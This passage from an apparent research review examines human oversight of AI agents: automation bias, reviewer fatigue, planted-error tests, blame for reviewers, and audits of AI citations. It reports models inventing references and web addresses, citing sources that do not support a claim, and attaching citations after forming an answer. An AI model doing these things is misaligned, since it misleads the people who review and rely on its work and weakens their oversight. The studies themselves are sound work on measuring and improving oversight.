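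*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, a related failure to monitor automation closely enough. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A company therefore can't assume that a warning, a training course or a second reviewer will solve the problem.

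Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The classic way to hold operators' attention was to make them keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Skills also fade without use, so a former expert who has only monitored for years may not be ready to take over. And companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

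Some of these findings apply better than others to reviewing agents' work. The half-hour limit comes from watching a live display, whereas the reviewer of a finished bundle can set the pace, take a break and choose what to open. Checking a result can also be much easier than producing it, as when the reviewer only has to recount labels. The problem of rare errors does apply, since a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 reports has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

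Bainbridge's paper also gives a reason to keep trails. If people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow. Otherwise, someone who disagrees with the result can't trace the steps back to where the disagreement begins. Bainbridge would have automatic alarms watch for rare faults, much as Dai and colleagues had a script compare two accounts of a run, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

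Mitchell and colleagues believe that agents make the old problem worse, and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate the work lose practice in gathering and questioning evidence, and newcomers may never acquire the skill. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, approvals from tired reviewers reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next reviewer's job harder.

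The evidence for this is still early. Some of it is developers' own accounts of boredom, and one experiment measured brain activity while people wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from auditing an agent. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and doesn't demonstrate it in a working system.

The proposed remedies are practical, and several would work alongside an evidence trail:

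- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, instead of asking for approval at every step.
- Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks.
- Nobody reviews work whose approval would benefit them, and managers drop targets that reward a high volume of approvals.
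- The company watches for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the last of these is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge staff. People may also dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the work reviewers see and recording how many they catch, as do Reid and colleagues. If a reviewer misses several in a row, the company could give them a break, a different task or retraining. For past cases, which have no planted errors, Reid and colleagues suggest that evaluators with ample time first establish the right answer. The company can then compare that answer with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

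A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a hit rate of 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The company also has to count false alarms, and planted errors only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes somebody anticipated.

Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, since they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. If one report in 50 is faulty and the company plants an error in another one in 50, half the errors reviewers see are artificial. Telling reviewers promptly which errors were planted would at least keep them from blaming the agent for those. But reviewers who know about the tests may also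 be more alert than usual, so the results could overstate how well reviewers normally perform in a workplace that tests only occasionally.

Reid and colleagues propose another test that suits evidence trails particularly well. Reviewers receive the records of a completed job and reconstruct what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. The company measures their accuracy, speed and confidence. If reviewers are confident but wrong, the records are reassuring them without helping them understand the job.

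### Who takes the blame

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policy documents, mostly proposed or enacted laws, and finds that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, typically with worse results. Some policies require reviewers to understand the algorithm, but Green argues that explanations and transparency don't make reviewers better at finding its mistakes.

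Requiring oversight can therefore make a bad tool acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if the score can never change a sentence, it has no purpose, and if it does change sentences, the court's concerns about accuracy and fairness still apply.

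Requiring human oversight also gives leaders somebody to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man on an incorrect face-recognition match, the technology companies blamed the people who used the system, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system. An evidence trail could make it easier to blame the reviewer, since the company could prove that the reviewer had all the files.

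Green would instead require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm. A company that followed this principle would have to show that its reviewers catch more errors with the trail before it counted their review as a safeguard.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Reviewers may be better at overruling an agent on claims they can check, such as a count of correct labels, than judges are at overruling a risk score.

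Defenders also point out that Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a decision. Records can be useful long afterwards, even if no vigilant reviewer was present when the decision was made, because they can deter misconduct. Suppose hiding a failed training run is worth $10,000 to a supplier, customers audit one project in 20, and an audit exposes the omission half the time. A supplier who cares only about money is deterred if the penalty exceeds $10,000 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = $400,000. If the supplier writes the only log, the chance of exposure may be close to zero, and then no realistic penalty is enough. Deterrence works on the people who run an agent, but as Reid and colleagues observe, nobody can sanction the AI itself.

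Records also help investigators reconstruct a failure, although Reid and colleagues warn that harm sometimes results from many individually reasonable actions rather than a single step. People harmed by a decision can use records to seek redress. Green is less hopeful about this, because many people lack the means or knowledge to request a review, and the review comes after the harm.

Records can also protect reviewers. If the trail shows that managers gave a reviewer 90 seconds for a report that needed an hour, the trail is evidence against the managers. For this to work, the company has to record review times and queue lengths as well as the agent's actions, and let the reviewer use those records.

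These replies refute the claim that records are useless, but they don't show that reviewers catch more errors when they have a trail. The sceptics' premises on that point need testing.

### What would refute each premise

All four premises are at least partly empirical, but most of the human-factors research compares people with and without automation. The relevant comparison is between reviewers with and without a trail. Microsoft's studies of agent traces and an experiment on how sources affect people's reliance on AI come closer to it.

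| Premise | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers lack the time | Under their normal workload, reviewers complete the important checks, and their hit rate doesn't fall on busy days |
| A record looks like diligence | People accept faulty reports no more often when a long but irrelevant record comes with them than when there is no record |
| People relax when a system seems checked | After months of mostly sound reports marked "verified", reviewers open as much evidence and catch as many planted errors as they did at the start |
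| The blamed reviewer couldn't have caught the error | Other reviewers with the same training, time and tools usually catch it |

The irrelevant record in the second test helps researchers separate the effect of a trail's presence from the effect of its contents. A genuine trail might help reviewers find some errors while its mere presence makes them careless about others, and comparing it only with no trail could hide that carelessness.

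No experiment can settle how much blame a reviewer deserves compared with the manager who set the workload. A high hit rate also would not answer Green's objection that some uses of algorithms, such as police face recognition, are unjust even when the algorithm is accurate and the oversight works.

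## Whether cited evidence exists and supports the claim

The case for linking claims to evidence assumes that the links are good. A reviewer who opens a bad link wastes the check, and a reviewer who doesn't open it may trust a claim that has nothing behind it. Citations by AI systems can fail in four ways:

1. The source does not exist. The model invented a paper, a court case or a web address.
2. The link is dead, or the page behind it has changed since the model read it.
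3. The source exists but doesn't support the claim.
4. The source supports the claim, but played no part in producing it.

Software can test whether a cited source exists and whether its link opens. Judging whether the source supports the claim requires reading it, and nobody can tell from the finished text alone whether the model used the source.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually summarise the quality of citations with two rates:

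citation recall = claims with full support from their citations ÷ all claims
citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose an AI report makes 10 claims and gives 12 citations. Six claims are fully supported by eight of the citations. A seventh claim compares a new classifier with another, but its only citation covers just the new one. Two more claims have three citations between them, none of which supports its claim, and the last claim has no citation. Recall, the share of claims that are fully supported, is 6/10, or 60%. Precision, the share of citations that support their claims, is 9/12, or 75%, if partial support counts.

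Deleting the three useless citations would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%, so a system can improve its precision by citing less. Both rates also treat all claims as equally important. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer to a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer had five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice" but none on "three months", the only information the reader wanted. Neither rate shows that a claim is true, since the source may be wrong.

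Researchers began this kind of measurement in about 2023, when Liu, Zhang and Liang tested search engines that write their own answers. The ALCE benchmark, from the same year, tested models on citing passages sentence by sentence from a fixed collection. In several newer audits, researchers follow links to the live web instead.

### Invented cases and papers

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving such material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and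 doesn't think the total is large.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The database can't show how often AI invents a case, because it contains only inventions that somebody noticed and a court wrote about.

Scientific papers allow a better estimate because researchers can check whole reference lists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the study used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.21% on bioRxiv, two servers for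 papers that haven't yet been through peer review. It was 0.27% in a sample of published biomedical papers and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law.

If those trends continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. They were spread across many papers, with a few in each, so a reader who checks two or three references will usually find nothing wrong.

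Existing safeguards miss most invented references, even though looking up a title takes under a minute. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references in arXiv submissions get past moderators, who aren't asked to audit reference lists. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions, so editors and peer reviewers evidently don't always check the citations they could verify.

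Other counts also point to a rise in fabricated references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in the *Lancet* that found fabricated references in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

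Automated counts can also be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced to any source. That result did not hold up when it was rechecked after a reader's question. The software had read the references from PDF files, where a lost space can make a real identifier look invented and a fragment of a table can look like a missing paper. A baseline from before ChatGPT, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, guards against this because the same software errors would appear there too.

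### Invented and dead web addresses

If a web address doesn't open, the model may have invented it, or a real page may have disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. The archive is incomplete, so some addresses counted as invented may have belonged to real pages that it never saved.

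One study tested ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Between 5% and 18% of the web addresses each system cited didn't open, and 3–13% had apparently never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst results in its deep-research mode, which searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report. It cited 113 addresses per question and apparently invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. For OpenAI's deep-research agent, 10.1% of addresses didn't open, but about two-thirds of those belonged to real pages that had gone offline. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models had apparently invented every address that didn't open.

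The failure rate also varied by subject. On a second set of questions written by experts, 17.4% of the web addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited for health and medicine didn't open, compared with 4.0% for mathematics.

Automatic checking can greatly reduce the number of broken web addresses in citations. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests an address and let them correct their answers. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model used the same program but kept generating addresses that had already failed. The program couldn't determine whether another 10–20% of addresses worked, often because the site blocks automated visitors, though most of a sample of these did work.

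The test checks only whether a link opens. A model that detects a dead link could replace it with any working page on the same topic, even one that doesn't support the claim. Rao and colleagues also didn't check whether the working pages had changed since the model read them, so their figures leave out part of the problem that stored copies would solve.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

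In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a team at the accounting firm PwC had 14 models research 130 questions and write reports with links. Software matched each sentence to its link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of pages that supported the sentence citing them ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5).

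*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar but milder pattern when it audited 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents. Only about 35 of the identifiers were made up, mostly clinical-trial numbers that one model gave from memory. Of the citations that did exist, 15.9% (roughly 770) pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim. A check that only looked up identifiers would have missed all of these.

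| Audit | Systems | Apparently invented | Link doesn't open | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Ten search and deep-research systems | 3–13% | 5–18%, including inventions | Not tested |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models with web search | Not separated from dead links | 0–6% | 23–61% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Biomedical agents | 0.7% | – | 15.9% of real sources |

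Onweller and colleagues' figures for how often citations support the text may be too low. The judge failed a citation when it was uncertain, as well as when the page contradicted the sentence or didn't mention its claim. If a paragraph had one link at the end, the software tested that link against every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. The relevance check used only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the support check had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down.

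These problems don't easily explain why citation support fell when the researchers let two models search more. As the number of tool calls rose from two to 150, the share of citations with support fell from about 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from about 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Longer research may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. A long list of working links therefore doesn't show that the research was careful. Newer models may do better.

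Lawyers face the same problem with real cases. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free lookup tool checks citations against more than 18 million in its records. The tool identifies a fake case immediately, but checking whether a real case supports the argument requires what Hicks calls "a careful read". A real case may also no longer be good law. Hicks cites a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A lawyer can't detect this by reading the cited opinion, but can with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case.

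### How software judges support

Nobody can read every source behind thousands of reports, so most large audits use a model to judge whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that if the passage is true, the claim must be too. Older systems used small classifiers trained for this task. Newer ones give a general language model the claim, the source and instructions, and ask for a yes or no with a reason.

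*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that cites a calculus textbook for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. A good judge should pass the citation for relevance, because the textbook discusses Taylor series, but fail it for support, because the textbook defines them as infinite sums.

The study, also from PwC, tested eight models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from one long report. The researchers had planted errors in about 60% of the report's claims. Six models voted on the correct answers, and a person then reviewed every decision and settled any disagreements between the models. On whether a citation supported its claim, the judges' agreement with those answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 in Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.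 The differences between judges were small enough that they could be due to chance, even though the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors, such as a half-truth or a fact credited to the wrong person, and nearly all the claims that reversed the source's meaning. Their most common mistake was rejecting good citations, which they did between 18% and 47% of the time. Models cast the first votes on the correct answers, and two of those models were also among the eight judges, so the answers may contain some of the same errors the judges make.

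A strict judge can make a system look much worse than it is. The measured rate of support is

measured support = S × (1 − R) + (1 − S) × A,

where S is the true rate, R is the share of good citations the judge rejects and A is the share of bad ones it accepts. If 80% of citations are good, and the judge rejects 30% of the good ones and accepts 5% of the bad ones, the audit reports 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 57%. Several of the scores in Onweller and colleagues' audit are close to that figure. They checked 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand but didn't report how often it was right, so the true rates could be a good deal higher.

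AI judges can also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers picked 80 claims that they considered central to AI-written reports and checked the sources. An AI judge agreed with them on whether the sources supported every part of a claim in 69% of cases, and on 75% of individual citations. In 85% of the disagreements about claims, the AI rated the claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. The AI therefore put the share of fully supported claims roughly 20 percentage points higher than the researchers did.

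The difference may be due to the task. Leung and colleagues planted definite errors, such as a wrong date, while the experts required the sources to support every aspect they considered important in a claim. Unclear writing also caused some of the disagreement. Agreement rose to 75% and 81% without the claims from the research tool Elicit, which the experts found confusing. An audit's rate of support therefore means little unless someone has compared its judge's decisions with people's on the same kind of claim.

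### Citations attached after the answer

A model can also generate an answer from its training and then look for a source to attach, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have picked the document because it matched an answer it had already generated. They call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

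Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then run a separate search for sources. Others give the model the documents first and ask it to cite as it writes, which makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them. The text looks the same in either case. In their survey, Wang and colleagues make the more general point that runs that proceeded differently can have identical links between claims and evidence.

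To detect post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had a model, Command R+, answer questions with citations. They then copied a few words from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a document that didn't support the answer, and asked again. A model that cites what it has read should ignore the added words. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document in 12% of tests if the document was chosen at random and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. The often-quoted 57% is a share of these tests, not of the model's ordinary citations.

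Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model and stricter scoring. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. Planting four words like this moved 9–15% of citations across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 3% on a set based on ordinary web pages.

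Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents built from the same model, which developers had trained by rewarding correct final answers. The agents were no more faithful than the original model. The experiment could reliably detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a small improvement is possible but a large one is unlikely. This result makes sense because the reward doesn't depend on which source the agent cites.

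These tests show that models sometimes choose citations by matching words. They don't directly show where an answer came from, so a model whose citation didn't change may still have answered from memory. A more direct test is to change the relevant fact in the cited document and see whether the model changes its answer or cites something else.

Whether a model used a source to reach its answer or found it afterwards matters little to a reviewer checking one claim, as Fok and Weld argued. It matters more when the reviewer draws conclusions about claims they haven't checked. Suppose an AI medical assistant recommends ten drug doses from memory and attaches a guideline that agrees with each. A reviewer who checks three of them may conclude that the assistant follows the guidelines, and trust it with a drug whose guideline changed last month. A model that looks for support after deciding on an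 answer may also pass over sources that disagree, and the reviewer can't tell from a correct citation that those sources exist.

### What a stored copy changes

A stored, hashed copy solves the problem of dead and changed links, provided the harness saved the page when the model read it. The benefit is limited. In Rao and colleagues' test of ten systems, dead links to pages that had once existed made up at most 6.6% of any system's addresses. None of these audits measured how many working pages had changed.

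Requiring every citation to point to a saved copy would stop an invented case or web address before a reviewer saw it, because a harness can't save a page that never existed. The harness has to save the copies itself, or the agent could supply a fake document to match the citation. The rule would also flag some genuine sources that the harness failed to save, such as pages behind a paywall.

A source can be stored and still not support the claim it is cited for. If the agents in the *OpenBioRQ* audit had stored every source, missing copies would have exposed about 35 citations, but the roughly 770 that didn't support their claims would still have had valid hashes. Storage does make those errors easier to find, because a person and an AI judge can read exactly the same text and someone else can repeat the check later.

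Copies alone also can't show whether the agent used a source, but the log can help. If the agent wrote a sentence at 10:02 and first opened the cited paper at 10:05, it added the citation afterwards. If it opened the paper first, it may have relied on the paper or ignored it, and only reruns could show which.

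## Whether people open sources and judge answers better

A citation that supports its claim makes no difference if nobody reads it. To study how readers use sources, researchers show people an AI's answers, some right and some wrong, and vary what comes with each answer. The most informative experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), found that links to sources helped people reject wrong answers. The gain was modest, and most participants never opened a link.

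### Links below an answer

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In 13 cases ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants said they judged an answer by its supporting details, its sources and whether it contradicted itself.

The main experiment tested these features on 308 American adults, with an analysis plan registered in advance. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included a paragraph of explanation, and half had three clickable links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, randomly assigned to the questions. Participants could open the links,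 but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

In the table, d′ and c are calculated from the study's averages, with the rejection of a wrong answer counted as a hit. The time and confidence figures are for the questions Theta got wrong.

| What came with the answer | Participant right when Theta was right | Participant right when Theta was wrong | Minutes | Confidence (1–7) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
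| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 0.89 | 4.92 | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.05 | 5.47 | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.39 | 5.43 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.44 | 5.61 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative d′ in the first row means that people with no help accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

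Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. The difference between those two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the six-point rise on right answers was not significant by itself.

Chatbots usually give an explanation along with their links, so the last row is closest to everyday use. People who saw both an explanation and links rejected 23.1% of wrong answers, more than people who saw only an explanation but barely more than people with no help. They were also more confident than people with no help, even though more than three-quarters of them gave the wrong answer.

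When answers had no explanation, sources also added about 11 seconds to the time readers spent on a right answer and 30 seconds to the time they spent on a wrong one. If ten answers in every 100 are wrong, a reader would spend about 22 extra minutes on the 100 answers and catch one more error. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for a checker's time, this would cost about $22, so it is worthwhile if catching an error is worth more than that.

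The links behind these figures were all real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate. Links as unreliable as those in the audit by Onweller and colleagues would probably help less. The questions were trivia that participants knew little about, and nothing depended on their answers. A specialist reviewing work in a familiar field might get more from a source, or might need it less.

Some errors were visible without opening any sources. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil was said to have more than two-thirds of the continent's people, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 16.7% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so differences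 between the questions could explain part of this gap.

### What clicking does

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Another 33 opened sources for one answer, 18 for two, 23 for three, and 45 for all four answers that had them. Overall, participants opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that had sources. In the earlier sessions, when participants thought aloud on a call with a researcher, they did so for 64%.

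When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time and those who didn't were right 24.2% of the time. The experiment can't show that clicking caused this 13-point difference, because participants chose whether to click. Those who did may have been more careful, or may have clicked because they already doubted the answer. They also spent about twice as long on each question (2.11 minutes against 1.08), and the extra thought might have helped by itself. The researchers can measure the effect of offering sources, because they randomly chose which answers had links.

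Even the people who clicked a link accepted 63% of the wrong answers. When a link opens a whole web page, the reader still has to find the relevant figure, and some people may have given up or misread it.

People who left the links closed were also right slightly more often than people who had no links (24.2% against 19.5% when Theta was wrong). That gap is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, people got some of the benefit of sources without opening them, perhaps because a web address hinted at the answer. An experiment that required a random half of its participants to open a source could separate the effect of reading from differences between people who choose to open sources and people who don't.

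### Links as a sign of quality

Unopened links can also do harm, because people treat them as a sign that somebody has done the research. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with a large, nationally representative US sample. Participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search on average, but links and citations raised their trust in it, even when they were incorrect or invented.

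*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found much the same. Participants saw chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them picked at random. Trust was higher when there were citations, even random ones, and lower when people checked them. Participants again chose whether to check, so checking may not have caused the lower trust. Both results concern trust, so they don't show how many errors people missed.

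These findings fit the sceptics' worry that a record can look like diligence even if no one has read it. They don't contradict Kim and colleagues, who also found that sources made people more confident. In that experiment, the source pages were good enough to outweigh the effect of the added confidence.

Few people seem to check sources when nobody prompts them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and gave no instructions about references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked them only about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The exact rates mean little with so few students, but they are consistent with the larger experiment.

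People describe their own habits more favourably. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots. About 95% reported verifying answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people reported always doing so. Both findings can be true if people check the answers they care about and skip the trivial ones. Of those surveyed, 39% gave an important or high-stakes subject as a reason for double-checking.

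The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The topic was the care of a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. Below or within it, the screenshot had one of these indicators:

- nothing
- a label, a speech bubble or a percentage giving the chatbot's confidence
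- icons for its sources
- source icons with a sentence on how widely accepted the answer was

On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. They therefore rated a chatbot that recommended five times the usual starting dose as nearly as accurate as one that answered correctly. Answers with source icons scored highest, at 3.79, but no two indicators differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The type of indicator accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in the ratings. Its small effects on trust disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right.

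Warren and colleagues point out that participants could not open links in a screenshot and had no decision to make. The experiment therefore tests only the appearance of a source label, not its contents. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which runs its own chatbot, but the results were not favorable to the indicators.

### Evidence on the same page

People may rarely click on sources partly because they have to leave the answer and search through another page. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested a setting where two short evidence documents were on the same screen, in boxes that each opened with one click. The 208 participants, all members of the public, assessed eight claims that an AI had already judged true or false. They had up to five minutes per claim and chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

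In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. They all had access to the evidence, so we don't know how they would have done without it. Rejecting a wrong verdict was also easier than answering correctly, because a participant could ask for more research without knowing the truth.

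The experiment did randomly vary the explanation. Some people saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation of which parts of the evidence mattered most. Among those without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some people apparently rely on an explanation instead of opening the evidence it describes. Doing so caused no measurable harm here, since all the groups used wrong verdicts about equally often. Kim and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same habit. When Theta was right, people opened sources for 25.0% of the answers with explanations and 28.2% of those without, a difference that fell just short of significance.

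Participants also complained that the documents didn't name their sources. Some tried to guess the source from the format and language, and several trusted evidence more because it contained statistics. A short extract therefore needs a label naming its source, or readers will judge it by its style.

Quotations may reduce the effort further. Eight chatbot users interviewed by Warren and colleagues tended to prefer extracts from a source to a bare link. One liked a design because "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source". Another admitted skipping links when in a rush. These are preferences, and people also like explanations that mislead them, so researchers still need to test whether quotations help people catch more errors.

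### Highlights that save time and hide errors

*HoT* (2025) comes closer to such a test. The system marks the key facts in a question and highlights the parts of the AI's answer that rely on them, so a reader can see which fact each step uses. The researchers collected 60 right and 60 wrong answers to mathematics and reading questions and made a copy of each without highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to judge answers with or without highlights.

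| | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62 | 78.8% | 72.2% | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| With highlights | 47 | 84.5% | 54.8% | 1.14 | 0.45 |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster, but they accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, and caught many fewer errors. The d′ and c figures, again calculated from the averages, suggest that most of the change was a greater willingness to accept answers, with perhaps some loss in the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

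The researchers argue that highlights could still raise overall accuracy, because AI answers are usually right. The figures support this if fewer than about a quarter of answers are wrong. If ten in 100 were wrong, students with highlights would judge about 82 of the 100 correctly, compared with 78 for those without. But the students with highlights would also let through 4.5 wrong answers instead of 2.8, so highlights would be a poor choice for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors.

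The model produced these highlights, so they show which facts it presents as relevant. Wang and colleagues would class them as declared links, the weakest kind in their survey. A highlight can connect a step to a real fact that the step misuses, and a clear match may discourage the reader from checking the reasoning.

Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

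### One claim at a time

PaperTrail's claim-by-claim links lowered researchers' trust in the AI but not their reliance on its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the system with 38 scientists and engineers at NASA, but excluded 12 who had rushed without using the tools, typed gibberish or had serious trouble with delays.

The remaining 26 participants each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against critical reviewers. Each participant used PaperTrail for one task and, for the other, a simpler interface where clicking a highlighted sentence showed the original passage word for word. The experiment therefore compared claim-by-claim matching with quotations, and nobody worked without sources.

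| Measure | Quotations | PaperTrail | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes (p = 0.015) |
| Share of the draft kept (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes (p = 0.026) |

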